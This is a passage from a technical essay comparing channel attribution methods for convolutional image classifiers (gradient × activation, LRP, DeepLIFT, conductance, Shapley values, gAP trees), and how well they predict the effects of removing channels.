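2. whether the method takes slopes only at the real input or along a path from a baseline
3. whether it keeps evidence that lowers its target
4. whether it cuts weak branches

### The bias and the path

The first two choices account for the difference between the rows with 6 and −4 and those with 7 and −3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that gradient × activation, basic LRP and the Rescale rule differ only in how they define the slope at each ReLU. Each method follows every route from a channel to the output and multiplies together the weights and ReLU slopes along it.

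Here f is the activation function, z is a unit's total input, and z′ is its total input at the baseline. The last column gives the slope at b2, where z = 2 and z′ = −2. The rows for shared biases and conductance extend the same idea to this network.

| Method | Slope at a ReLU | Slope at b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | f′(z) | 1 |
| LRP, bias absorbed | f(z) / z | 2/2 = 1 |
| LRP, bias shared out | f(z) / (z − bias) | 2/4 = ½ |
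| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | 2/4 = ½ |
| Conductance | average of f′ along the path | ½ |

The slope at b1 is 1 in every row. If g is the slope at b2, the scores are

a1: 8 − 2g

a2: −2 − 2g

The values are 6 and −4 when g = 1, and 7 and −3 when g = ½. Five of the eight methods therefore differ only in their value of g.

Sharing out the bias and averaging along a path have the same effect here because the bias of −2 also keeps b2 at zero for half of the path. With a positive bias, the two choices give different results. If the bias of b2 were +1, b2 would be 5 and the logit would be 1. Since b2 would then be positive along the whole path, conductance and the Rescale rule would give 6 and −4, the same as gradient × activation. LRP with the bias shared out would give 5.5 and −4.5.

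Taking the slope at a single point can also make scores jump. Suppose the bias of b2 were −4.01, so that b2 was just closed. Gradient × activation would give a2 a score of −2. Raising the bias to −3.99 would open b2 slightly and lower the logit only from 6 to 5.99, but a2's score would double to −4. The conductance of a2 would change only from −2 to −2.005. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes such jumps as artefacts of a discontinuous gradient and presents the Rescale rule as a way to avoid them.

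### Opposing evidence and weak branches

Positive-only LRP and the top-1 tree both keep only the route from a1 through b1, but they give a1 scores of 4 and 8, respectively. The tree's score is the route's full contribution. Positive-only LRP distributes the logit, which is only 4 because the opposing routes reduced it, and the one surviving route gets all of it. Positive-only LRP discards the other routes by sign, while the tree discards them by rank.

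Samek and colleagues point out that, when activations are non-negative, the positive-only rule is the same as the rule in Excitation Backprop, a method published in 2016. Results from the two methods on a ReLU network therefore don't independently support each other.

At least some inputs contain evidence against the network's answer, which a method that keeps only positive evidence would miss. When Ancona and colleagues blacked out the pixels of a handwritten digit, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, the network's output rose, so some of those pixels had been lowering it.

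### Basic LRP is gradient × activation

The rows for gradient × activation and LRP with the bias absorbed agree in any ReLU network, not only in this one. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved this by working down from the output one layer at a time. The claim is that in every layer

Ri = ai · ∂y/∂ai

where Ri is the relevance of unit i, ai its activation and y the logit.

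The logit y is the sum of ai·wi over the units in the last hidden layer, plus a bias, where ai is the activation of unit i and wi is its weight. The basic rule gives unit i the fraction ai·wi / y of the logit, so the unit receives ai·wi. The gradient of y with respect to ai is wi, so multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the same number in this layer.

Now suppose it holds for the units j of some layer, so that Rj = aj · ∂y/∂aj. The basic rule gives a unit i in the layer below

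Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj) · aj · ∂y/∂aj

= ai · Σj wij · (aj / zj) · ∂y/∂aj

The ratio aj / zj is 1 when the ReLU of unit j is open, because aj then equals zj, and 0 when it is closed, because aj is then 0. The ratio is therefore the slope of the ReLU, and the sum over j is the chain rule for ∂y/∂ai. This gives Ri = ai · ∂y/∂ai, and the same step works for every lower layer.

The proof depends on several conditions:

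- The network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max pooling. Max pooling qualifies because the largest input gets all the relevance and also has a slope of 1.
- The biases stay in the denominators. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input with a constant activation of 1, which keeps its own share.
- The constant ε is too small to matter.
- The basic rule applies in every layer. The usual mixtures of rules break the equality.

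The equality can fail badly with other activation functions. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio f(z) / z is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. On digit networks with sigmoid or softplus units, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule didn't produce meaningful maps. Tanh passes through zero, so its ratio stays moderate, but that ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, not the gradient.

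The equality also affects how to read published comparisons. On VGG-16, which meets the first condition, LRP and gradient × activation differ only if the version of LRP departs from the basic rule or changes how it treats the biases. This applies to a test by Cheng and colleagues, which lists the two as separate methods on that network.

### Why three methods agree on 7 and −3

Conductance, the Rescale rule and LRP with the bias shared out are different methods that happen to agree on the small network. To see why, let uj be the sum of a unit's weighted inputs without its bias. With a zero baseline, all the inputs grow in proportion, so at a fraction s of the path the unit's total input is

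s · uj + bias

While the ReLU is open, the unit's activation changes at the rate uj. If it is open for a fraction φ of the path, its total change is φ · uj, so

φ = (change in activation) / uj

Conductance multiplies each input's contribution by φ because the contribution counts only while the ReLU is open. The right-hand side is the Rescale rule's slope, so these two methods must agree. LRP with the bias shared out splits the whole activation in proportion to uj, rather than only the change from the baseline. This makes no difference if the unit is inactive at the baseline, as b1 and b2 are.

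The agreement therefore requires inputs that rise in proportion, a single layer of ReLUs between the channels and the output, and no unit in that layer that is active at the baseline. Deeper networks rarely meet these conditions. Channels in a hidden layer have already passed through their own ReLUs, so they start to rise at different points on the path. Many units are also active when the baseline is a black image, because of their biases.

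The earlier version of the network, in which one pixel feeds both channels, shows the effect of timing. When b2 opens, a1 has completed two thirds of its rise but a2 only one third, so a1 supplies 0.67 of b2's final activation of 2 and a2 supplies 1.33. The Rescale rule uses only the two ends of the path and credits each channel with 1, as does LRP with the bias shared out. These two methods therefore still give 7 and −3 for a1 and a2, whereas conductance gives 7.33 and −3.33.

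Such errors can accumulate over several ReLU layers, because multiplying one average slope per layer only approximates the average slope over the whole path. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was still good on most of the tasks they tested, especially with simple models. Their tests scored inputs, so the results are weaker evidence about channels in the middle of a deep network.

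The approximation failed in networks that multiply activations together. In Ancona and colleagues' example, ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), the output is 2 when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes 1.33 to x1 and 0.67 to x2. The Rescale rule, if it uses the ordinary gradient for the product, attributes 2 to each, so the total is twice the output. Some CNNs contain such products, including squeeze-and-excitation networks, which multiply each channel by a factor computed from the whole layer.

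### Agreement does not settle what a score means

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × activation, basic LRP, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores in a purely linear model with no bias, when the baseline is zero. These scores are arithmetically correct, but they can still mislead someone who wants to know which channel carried the information.

Kindermans and colleagues describe this problem in terms of signals and distractors. Suppose x1 contains a signal plus a distractor, which is variation unrelated to the signal, and x2 contains only the distractor. A network can recover the signal by computing x1 − x2. If the signal is 1 and the distractor is 5, then x1 = 6, x2 = 5 and the output is 1. All four methods give x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of −5. The network does subtract x2, but x2 contains no information about the signal, and most of x1's score comes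 from the distractor that the subtraction removes. A reader could easily mistake x2 for strong evidence against the class.

In a small test on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer, Kindermans and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the images and judged the resulting maps by eye. The maps from basic LRP were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased, while maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. Citing earlier work that found less noise in higher layers, they suggest that the basic rule is reliable for high-level neurons and needs more care for low-level ones. If so, scores from the last few layers of a CNN deserve more trust than those near the pixels.

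### One map or a hierarchy?

Cheng and colleagues claim an advantage over LRP that the numbers above don't measure. They write that LRP mixes the importance of different channels as it moves down the network and produces a single map, whereas their method produces a hierarchy.

This is true of ordinary LRP, which adds up the messages that reach a channel from above, but Concept Relevance Propagation keeps those messages separate. Cheng and colleagues posted their preprint in January 2022, five months before that method appeared, so they could not have compared the two.

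Achtibat and colleagues use these messages to draw graphs that closely resemble a decomposition tree. In one, VGG-16 classifies a photograph as a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. They interpret channel 102 of a late layer as "animal on branch" and follow its two largest sources of relevance through two lower layers. Some of the channels they reach seem to respond to horizontal wood or something brown and knobby, others to colourful feathers and threads. The width of each line shows how much relevance flows along it.

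The proof for basic LRP makes the relationship between the two kinds of hierarchy exact. If each channel has a single position and the bias stays in the denominator, then

message from j to i = (link score of i in j) × ∂y/∂aj

For a1 and b1 this is 4 × 2 = 8. The link score measures how much a1 contributed to b1, and the gradient converts that amount into units of the logit.

### What is distinctive about a decomposition tree

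A single gAP split is gradient × activation averaged over positions, which is not new. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* notes that gradient × input is a first-order Taylor approximation with zero as the reference. It estimates how much the output would change if the channel went to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same. Engineers who prune networks, which means deleting channels to make the networks smaller and faster, use the same product as a "Taylor criterion". They usually take the gradient of the training loss and rank channels by the product's absolute value.

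Cheng and colleagues' addition is to select a few channels and repeat the split from each one's peak. An experiment showing that one gAP split scores channels accurately therefore supports gradient × activation in general, including basic LRP. Only a test of the selection itself can show whether the selected branches preserve the decision.

### Properties and cost

The choice between methods often depends on computing time, which is determined mainly by the number of backward passes. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, part of the documentation for an open-source attribution library from Facebook, lists one pass per image for gradient × activation and for DeepLIFT, and one per step for conductance. Even 50 steps are practical for a single layer of a single image, but the difference grows when tracing a whole hierarchy. A tree with three branches per split and five layers takes 121 passes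 with gAP and would take the same number with Concept Relevance Propagation. It would take 6,050 with conductance at 50 steps.

The Taylor interpretation shows that gradient × activation has an implicit baseline of zero activation. Captum lists the method as needing no baseline, which is true in the sense that the user doesn't have to supply one. Conductance requires the user to choose a baseline, which at least makes the comparison explicit. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents that the library can also return the gap between the sum of the conductances and the true change in the output.

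In the table below, "with conditions" means the masked backward passes of Concept Relevance Propagation, and "hidden target" means starting the calculation from a hidden channel instead of the logit.

| Method | Do a layer's scores add up? | Can scores be negative? | Link scores | User must choose a baseline | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | No | No, after a ReLU | No | No | 0 |
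| Gradient × activation | To the logit, if the biases are included | Yes | With a hidden target | No | 1 per target |
| Decomposition tree (gAP) | No, it omits most channels | Rarely among the top few | Yes | No | 121 for five layers and three branches |
| LRP, bias absorbed | To the logit, if the biases are included | Yes | With conditions | No | 1, plus 1 per condition |
| LRP, bias shared out | To the logit | Yes | With conditions | No | 1, plus 1 per condition |
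| LRP, positive-only | To the logit | No, if the logit is positive | With conditions | No | 1, plus 1 per condition |
| Conductance | To the change from the baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 per step; for links, 1 per step and upper channel |
| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | To the change from the baseline, unless the network multiplies activations | Yes | With a hidden target | Yes | 1 per target |

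## Do the scores predict what happens when channels are removed?

To remove a channel, researchers overwrite it with a fixed value, often zero, and run the network again. In the small network we can do this by hand:

| Removed | b1 | b2 | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 4 | |
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| a2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | +4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Removing a1 alone lowers the logit by 4, and removing a2 alone raises it by 4. If these effects added, removing both channels would leave the logit unchanged, but it lowers the logit by 4. Any method that gives each channel one score and predicts by adding the scores must therefore get at least one of these three results wrong.

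Gradient × activation gives a1 a score of 6, which is too high, and a2 a score of −4, which is correct. Conductance gives 7 and −3, which are both wrong for removing one channel, but their sum is correct for removing both. Positive-only LRP gives 4 and 0, which is correct for a1 and for the pair, but the 0 is wrong for a2 because removing that channel doubles the logit.

The error for a1 comes from a ReLU that closes partway through the removal. As a1 falls from 2 to 0.5, the logit falls by 3 per unit, as the gradient predicts, and reaches −0.5. At that point b1 closes, so removing the rest of a1 affects only b2 and raises the logit to 0.

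### Averaging over the order of removal

The effect of removing a1 depends on whether a2 is still there. Removing a1 first lowers the logit from 4 to 0, while removing it after a2 lowers the logit from 8 to 0. A Shapley value is the average of how much removing a channel lowers the logit, taken over all possible orders of removal, so a1's value is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Removing a2 first raises the logit by 4, and removing it after a1 changes nothing, so a2's value is (−4 + 0)/2 = −2. The two values add up to 4, the logit with both channels present.

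The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of a CNN. Write V(S) for the output when only the channels in the set S remain, and n for the number of channels. The Shapley value of channel i is

φi = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S without i)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the only way of dividing the output that satisfies three conditions: a channel that never changes the output gets zero, two interchangeable channels get the same value, and the values for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the values for each.

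Shapley values split any gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects equally among the channels involved. In the small network, the joint effect exceeds that sum by 4, so each of the two channels gets 2 on top of its own effect, giving 4 + 2 = 6 and −4 + 2 = −2. The effect of removing only a1 is still 4.

The exact calculation takes one run of the network for every possible set of channels, which is infeasible for a layer of 512. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, by sampling random orders. They stopped following an order once the network's performance had collapsed, and they concentrated the remaining samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. Each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster.

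### gAP on VGG-16

Cheng and colleagues tested gAP's link scores in 2022. They set one channel at a time to its average activation, recorded how much the target fell, and compared these drops with the scores. Their measure was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two lists lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Score | Logit → conv5_3 | conv5_3 → conv4_3 | conv4_3 → conv3_3 | conv3_3 → conv2_2 | conv2_2 → conv1_2 |
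|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gAP (average product) | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| Largest product | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Average gradient | 0.623 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.472 |
| Largest gradient | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.567 | 0.594 | 0.606 |

A second dataset, PASCAL VOC, gave nearly the same figures for gAP. Gradients alone had low correlations, which confirms that sensitivity is a poor substitute for contribution. Averaging over the whole map did better than taking its peak at every step.

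Each column covers one split, so the 0.895 at the bottom measures how well gAP predicts the effect of channels in conv1_2 on a channel in conv2_2. It doesn't show how well a path of five splits predicts the effect of an early channel on the logit. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every score were twice the true effect. A few channels in each layer contribute much more than the rest, so the correlation depends mainly on those few.

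For one image on VGG-16, computing the scores with gAP took about 50 milliseconds, while removing the channels one by one took about 10 seconds. This difference matters for an interactive tree or for thousands of images. For a single important decision, 10 seconds is not long, and removing the channels measures their actual effects.

A second experiment tested whether the selected branches preserve the decision. Cheng and colleagues built a tree from the predicted class, kept the top k channels at every split, and made predictions with only those channels. At k = 16, the reduced network predicted the same class as the original on almost every image.

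I find this result less impressive than it sounds, because the lower layers may have lost very little. Keeping 16 channels per split means keeping 16 in conv5_3, but up to 256 of the 512 in conv4_3 and possibly every channel below that. The tree also starts from the class the network had already chosen, so it tends to keep support for that class and drop support for its rivals, which makes agreement easier to reach. The result is still useful as a warning about the drawn trees, which keep only three channels per split.

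In the third experiment, the team removed the 5, 10, 15 or 20 channels that each method ranked highest and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Removing gAP's choices reduced accuracy more than removing those of conductance, internal influence, gradient × activation or LRP. To rank lower-layer channels for the final decision, gAP passed down only the importance of the upper-layer channels it had selected. The researchers think this reduces interference from unimportant channels.

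Since a single gAP split is gradient × activation, the gain over that method must come from the selection, so it is the best evidence for selecting. The LRP result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify the rule. The test also checks only the top of each ranking, so a method could get every suppressing channel wrong and still do well.

### Conductance on GoogLeNet

The conductance tests are older. In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and found the ten channels with the highest conductance for each. They silenced these one at a time by setting the bias to minus infinity, which makes the channel zero everywhere, and measured the fall in the top label's logit. They then did the same for three other scores, and ran a similar test on their sentiment network:

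| Score | Correlation on GoogLeNet | Correlation on the sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

If they repeated the whole procedure for each score, as their description suggests, each GoogLeNet correlation comes from a different set of ten channels. That could explain small differences between the correlations, but not a gap as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.07.

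Internal influence has a negative correlation because it leaves out the movement. In the sentiment network, the numbers that represent words are mostly negative, so this omission tends to reverse the sign.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many channels they had to remove before the network changed its answer. Going down the conductance ranking, they had to remove an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten channels with the highest internal influence, the answer changed for only 5 images. They don't report the same count for gradient × activation, the one method that had beaten conductance on correlation.

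Their last test involved no removal. They chose four sets of five labels, ranked channels by their total score on about 30 training images per label, and trained a simple linear classifier on the top few channels. These are its accuracies in percent over all four sets, where guessing would give 20%:

| Score used to choose channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
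| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance leads clearly with five channels. With twenty, its lead over gradient × activation is 3.4 points, or at most 14 of roughly 400 test images. The test shows that channels with high conductance carry information about the class, but it doesn't show what happens when they are removed, because a channel can carry such information even if the network makes little use of it.

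### Why single removals favour gradients

Dhamdhere and colleagues disputed the result in favour of gradient × activation. They write that removing channels one at a time is close to computing a discrete gradient, so it "artifactually" favours a score based on the gradient.

The argument is sound but incomplete. In a layer with hundreds of channels, removing one changes the input to each later unit only slightly, so few ReLUs switch. The output then changes almost linearly, at the rate given by its gradient, as it did in the small network for the first three quarters of a1's removal. Gradient × activation is the linear estimate of this change. Conductance averages over a long path from a black image, and most of that path is far from the point where the channel is removed.

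The same reasoning applies to gAP's correlations. A gAP link score is an average of gradient × activation, so a correlation of 0.985 mainly shows that VGG-16 is nearly linear over a change of one channel in conv5_3. This makes gAP a good estimate of the effect of removing a single channel, but the correlation is little evidence about larger changes. The correlations may also drop towards the early layers because those layers have fewer channels, and removing one of the 64 channels in conv1_2 is a bigger change than removing one of the 512 in conv5_3.

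I think the single-removal tests still measure the right thing if the question is what would happen without one particular channel, and gradient × activation answers that question well. The objection that the tests are rigged matters when people read the score as the channel's share of the decision, because a share should also make sense when several channels are removed at once.

More recent evidence fits this account. *From What to How* (2025) tested scores for the hidden components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by deleting components in order of their scores. Gradient × activation and Integrated Gradients did best overall. Integrated Gradients generally did best once many components had been deleted, but it requires one gradient calculation per integration step.

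### Removing many channels at once

Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer together. In a network for handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They compared the change in the top logit, measured relative to the average logit, with the sum of the neurons' scores. The table gives the mean absolute error:

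| Score | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |

DeepLIFT's default, which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, had the lowest error in both layers, by 8% in the first and 43% in the second. The other methods were almost tied, and more integration steps did not improve conductance.

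This result counts against the argument about single removals. If removing one channel at a time had been the gradient's only advantage, conductance should have done better than the gradient here, and it didn't. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie, because saturation can make the gradient fail badly in other networks. The paper also doesn't report how large the actual changes were, so the errors rank the methods but don't show whether any of them was accurate. The test also used single neurons, while a channel score adds up many of them.

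Completeness doesn't help much in this test. It guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of resetting the whole layer, but it doesn't limit the error for any smaller group of channels.

A larger test suggests that even the true effects of removing filters one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, over a thousand at a time, and measured the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. Predictions made by adding up the true effects of single removals had a correlation of only 0.34 with the results. Conductance and internal influence also had low correlations.

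Their own method, COAR, reached 0.65. For each image, it removes 100,000 random sets of filters and fits a linear regression to the outcomes, so each filter's score is its average effect when many others are also missing. COAR has an advantage because it is fitted to the same kind of removal that the test uses. Removing random filters from every layer is also very different from removing three chosen channels from one layer. But however good COAR is, 0.34 is still a rough ceiling on what gAP could achieve in this test, because gAP estimates the effects of single removals.

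COAR's scores are good enough to use for deliberately changing a network's decisions. Shah and colleagues removed three filters from ResNet-50 and corrected its label for one image from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Removing eight others reduced accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact.

Ghorbani and Zou found a similar concentration. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. It took removing about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance when they were ranked by conductance instead. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 40% after removing the top 20 filters by conductance and 8% after removing the top 20 by Shapley value.

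This comparison favours Shapley values by design, since both they and the test measure how much accuracy falls when filters are removed. Shapley values also summarise a network's behaviour over many images, so a filter that is essential to overall accuracy can contribute nothing to the network's decision about a particular photograph.

### What takes the channel's place?

The effect of removing a channel depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a1 and a2 both average 1 over many images. Setting a1 to its average lowers the logit from 4 to 1. Setting a2 to its average changes nothing because a2 is already 1, although a different replacement value raises the logit by 4.

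Both answers are valid. Replacing the channel's output with zero measures the effect of its whole signal, while replacing it with its average measures the effect of what was specific to this image. Ghorbani and Zou prefer the average because it blocks information about the image while keeping the signal to later layers at its usual strength.

A fair test should measure the score and the effect of removal from the same baseline, but several of these tests don't. Gradient × activation measures from zero, but Cheng and colleagues replaced channels with their average, so removing a channel already at its average would have no effect, whatever its score. Conductance measures from a black image, but Dhamdhere and colleagues set channels to zero, which can be a different baseline because biases can make a channel active even on a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues used the same baseline for both.

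| Experiment | Removed at one time | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, correlations | One channel | Its average activation |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues, correlations | One channel | Zero |
| Shrikumar and colleagues | 10% of a layer's neurons | Activation on a black image |
| Ghorbani and Zou | Many filters | Mean output over validation images |
| Shah and colleagues | 5% of all filters in ResNet-50 | Filter weights set to zero |

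Setting a channel to zero can be ambiguous. ResNet-50 applies batch normalisation after each convolution, so a filter with zero weights still passes on a constant that depends on the stored statistics.

Whatever value replaces a channel's activation, the later layers may receive a combination of activations that no image produces. In the version of the small network with a single pixel p, a1 = ReLU(2p) and a2 = ReLU(2p − 1), so a2 can be zero only if a1 is at most 1. Removing a2 while a1 stays at 2 gives a logit of 8, but no value of p can produce a logit above 4.67. The experiment correctly measures what the network computes in that state, but no input produces that state. Shah and colleagues make the same point in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal".

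Replacing the channel's activations with those it produces on a different image can reduce the problem. These values are realistic for that channel, although they may not fit with the activations of the other channels.

Another check is whether the damage comes from losing the channel's content or just from disturbing the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this for whole blocks of image classifiers. They compared replacing a block's output with its mean against a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but with its channels shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled version did almost exactly the same damage, so single removals there were very weak evidence of what a block computed. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, the real removal reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more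 than the shuffled one.

A comparable control for CNN channels is to remove randomly chosen ones. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured the effect on the insertion score, which is how quickly the class score rises as pixels are added in the order a heat map ranks them. Removing random sets of channels left about 99.5% of the insertion score intact. Removing sets of the same size, chosen because they supported the prediction, left 39% of it for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 43% on ResNet-50. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a similar contrast in image transformers, where removing the circuits it had identified lowered accuracy by 33.85 points and removing as many random units lowered it by 0.81.

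### Redundant channels

Single removals fail most clearly when two channels do the same job. Take

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − c1 − c2)

with c1 = c2 = 1. The output is 1. It stays at 1 if either channel goes and falls to 0 if both do. Single removals therefore give each channel a score of zero, and so does gradient × activation, because the ReLU is closed and the slope is zero. Shapley values give each channel ½. Conductance with a zero baseline also gives ½, since the output rises during the first half of the path and both channels share the credit.

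A correlation between gradient × activation and single removals can't reveal this mistake, because both measures share it. This is the main reason to be cautious about gAP's high figures. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest studying channels with overlapping maps together, which they leave for future work.

A network's redundancy depends partly on its training. Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a small CNN, to recognise gender from photographs of faces. They trained one copy with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the others learn to work without them. That copy still worked after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, but removing the 30 most valuable destroyed its performance.

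The most direct reply is to remove groups. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so the remaining blocks had been compensating for the content lost in each single removal. Kousar and Zia tested blocks rather than channels, but joint and single removals can be compared in the same way for any part of a network.

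Groups are also useful for testing links between hidden channels. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) define a CNN channel's most important inputs as the set whose removal most changes which image patches activate that channel. Testing every set would take too long, so they rank the inputs with a version of Integrated Gradients. They report a strong correlation between those scores and the change after removing one channel. Melander and colleagues use patterns of channels that contribute together to choose which channels to remove.

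A group test on a single tree takes very little compute. If the first split keeps three channels, there are seven ways to remove one or more of them, so seven extra runs of the network are enough to check whether their effects add up and to compute exact Shapley values for the three, with every other channel left in place.

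## Can the decision be split into groups of channels or learned concepts instead?

Even an accurate score explains little if nobody can tell what the channel represents. Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) found one in VGG-19, an image network. Channel 199 of a late layer helped to identify both birds and cars, and a bird detector built on that layer also responded to car wheels. If this channel adds 6 to a logit, we can't tell from that number whether the network detected a bird or a wheel.

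*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible reasons why a single channel can respond to several concepts (a polysemantic channel). The network may represent concepts as combinations of channels rather than as single channels, or it may learn more concepts than it has channels, so some concepts must share a channel. The paper proposes splitting a polysemantic channel into several channels that each respond to one concept.

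The number of concepts in a channel is partly a matter of judgement. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) groups the images that activate a channel most strongly. For one channel in a late layer of Inception-v3, this produced one group of underwater scenes, such as coral, and another of scuba divers. A looser similarity threshold merged the two groups.

A concept can also be spread over several channels. Suppose two channels feed the logit with weights 2 and −1. Each unit of "wheel" in the image adds 2 to the first channel and 1 to the second, and each unit of "feather" adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. An image with two units of wheel and one of feather gives activations of 5 and 4, so the logit is 2 × 5 − 4 = 6.

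The channels' exact output scores are 10 and −4. When the decision is split by concept instead, each unit of wheel adds 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 to the logit, and each unit of feather adds 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The wheel therefore accounts for the whole logit, which can't be seen from either channel score.

The concept scores depend on how we choose the concepts. The same activations can also be written as one unit of the pattern (2, 1) plus three units of the pattern (1, 1), and each part contributes 3. All three splits add up to 6, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. We need something else, such as a preference for explanations with few parts, a set of labelled images, or a change to how the network is trained.

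### Channels that contribute together

Melander and colleagues look for groups of channels that contribute together, using a method they call contribution decomposition (CODEC). For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they use Integrated Gradients to measure how much every channel in a layer of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit. The calculation is the same as for conductance, with ten steps from the baseline to the image. Summing over positions gives a table for each layer, with one number per channel for each image.

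A sparse autoencoder then looks for patterns in this table. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, and a sparse one uses only a few entries of the code at a time. Each entry stands for a mode, which is a list of channel weights, none of them negative:

contributions ≈ loading 1 × mode 1 + loading 2 × mode 2 + …

A loading is a mode's strength in one image. If three channels contribute 4, 2 and 1, the autoencoder might use one mode with weights (4, 2, 0) and another with weights (0, 0, 1), each with a loading of 1. The standard version has three times as many modes as the layer has channels. It maps every loading to a value between 0 and 1 and sets those below 0.9 to zero, so a mode is either absent or present at nearly full strength.

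On average across layers, the modes account for 85% of the variance in the contributions (R² = 0.85). The same procedure accounts for 84% when applied to activations, so the case for using contributions needs other evidence.

The modes cover only positive contributions so, like a decomposition tree, they show what raised the logit and omit what lowered it. The result also depends on whether positive and negative contributions are separated before or after summing over positions. The paper's formula for channel contributions sums first, so a channel that adds 5 in one corner and subtracts 4 in another counts as 1. In the experiments on a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues separate the signs first, which would make it 5. Either way, the modes don't add up to the change in the logit, although the channel scores they came from do, apart from the error of using ten steps.

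The table of contributions shows two trends even without the modes. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. Early channels also tended both to add a lot and to subtract a lot, a tendency that weakened in later layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both positive and negative contributions to remove the overlap between neighbouring edges and textures. Whatever the cause, positive and negative contributions probably cancel less within a late channel's total, which makes the total easier to interpret.

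Many modes matched ImageNet classes. One was active mainly for pandas. Modes built from contributions correlated more strongly with classes than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also correlated more strongly with classes than single channels did, although the autoencoder was trained without class labels.

Part of this advantage arises because the contributions are to the logit of the predicted class, so they depend on that class. In the last layer, a channel's contribution is roughly its average activation times its weight for the predicted class. All images that the network labels "panda" share those weights, so their contributions have a common pattern even if their activations differ.

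The individual modes are less certain than their match with classes. Melander and colleagues found that changing the random seed hardly changed the results, but they compared the sums of all modes related to each class rather than individual modes. Larger dictionaries produced more modes per class without improving the sums. One training run might therefore produce one "panda" mode and another three, in which case the number of modes would not be a property of ResNet-50.

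To show what a mode responds to, the researchers make a map by tracing the gradient back to the pixels through only that mode's main channels. Two modes related to violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. The maps use gradient × input, which takes less computation than the method that found the modes but doesn't show exactly the contributions that defined them.

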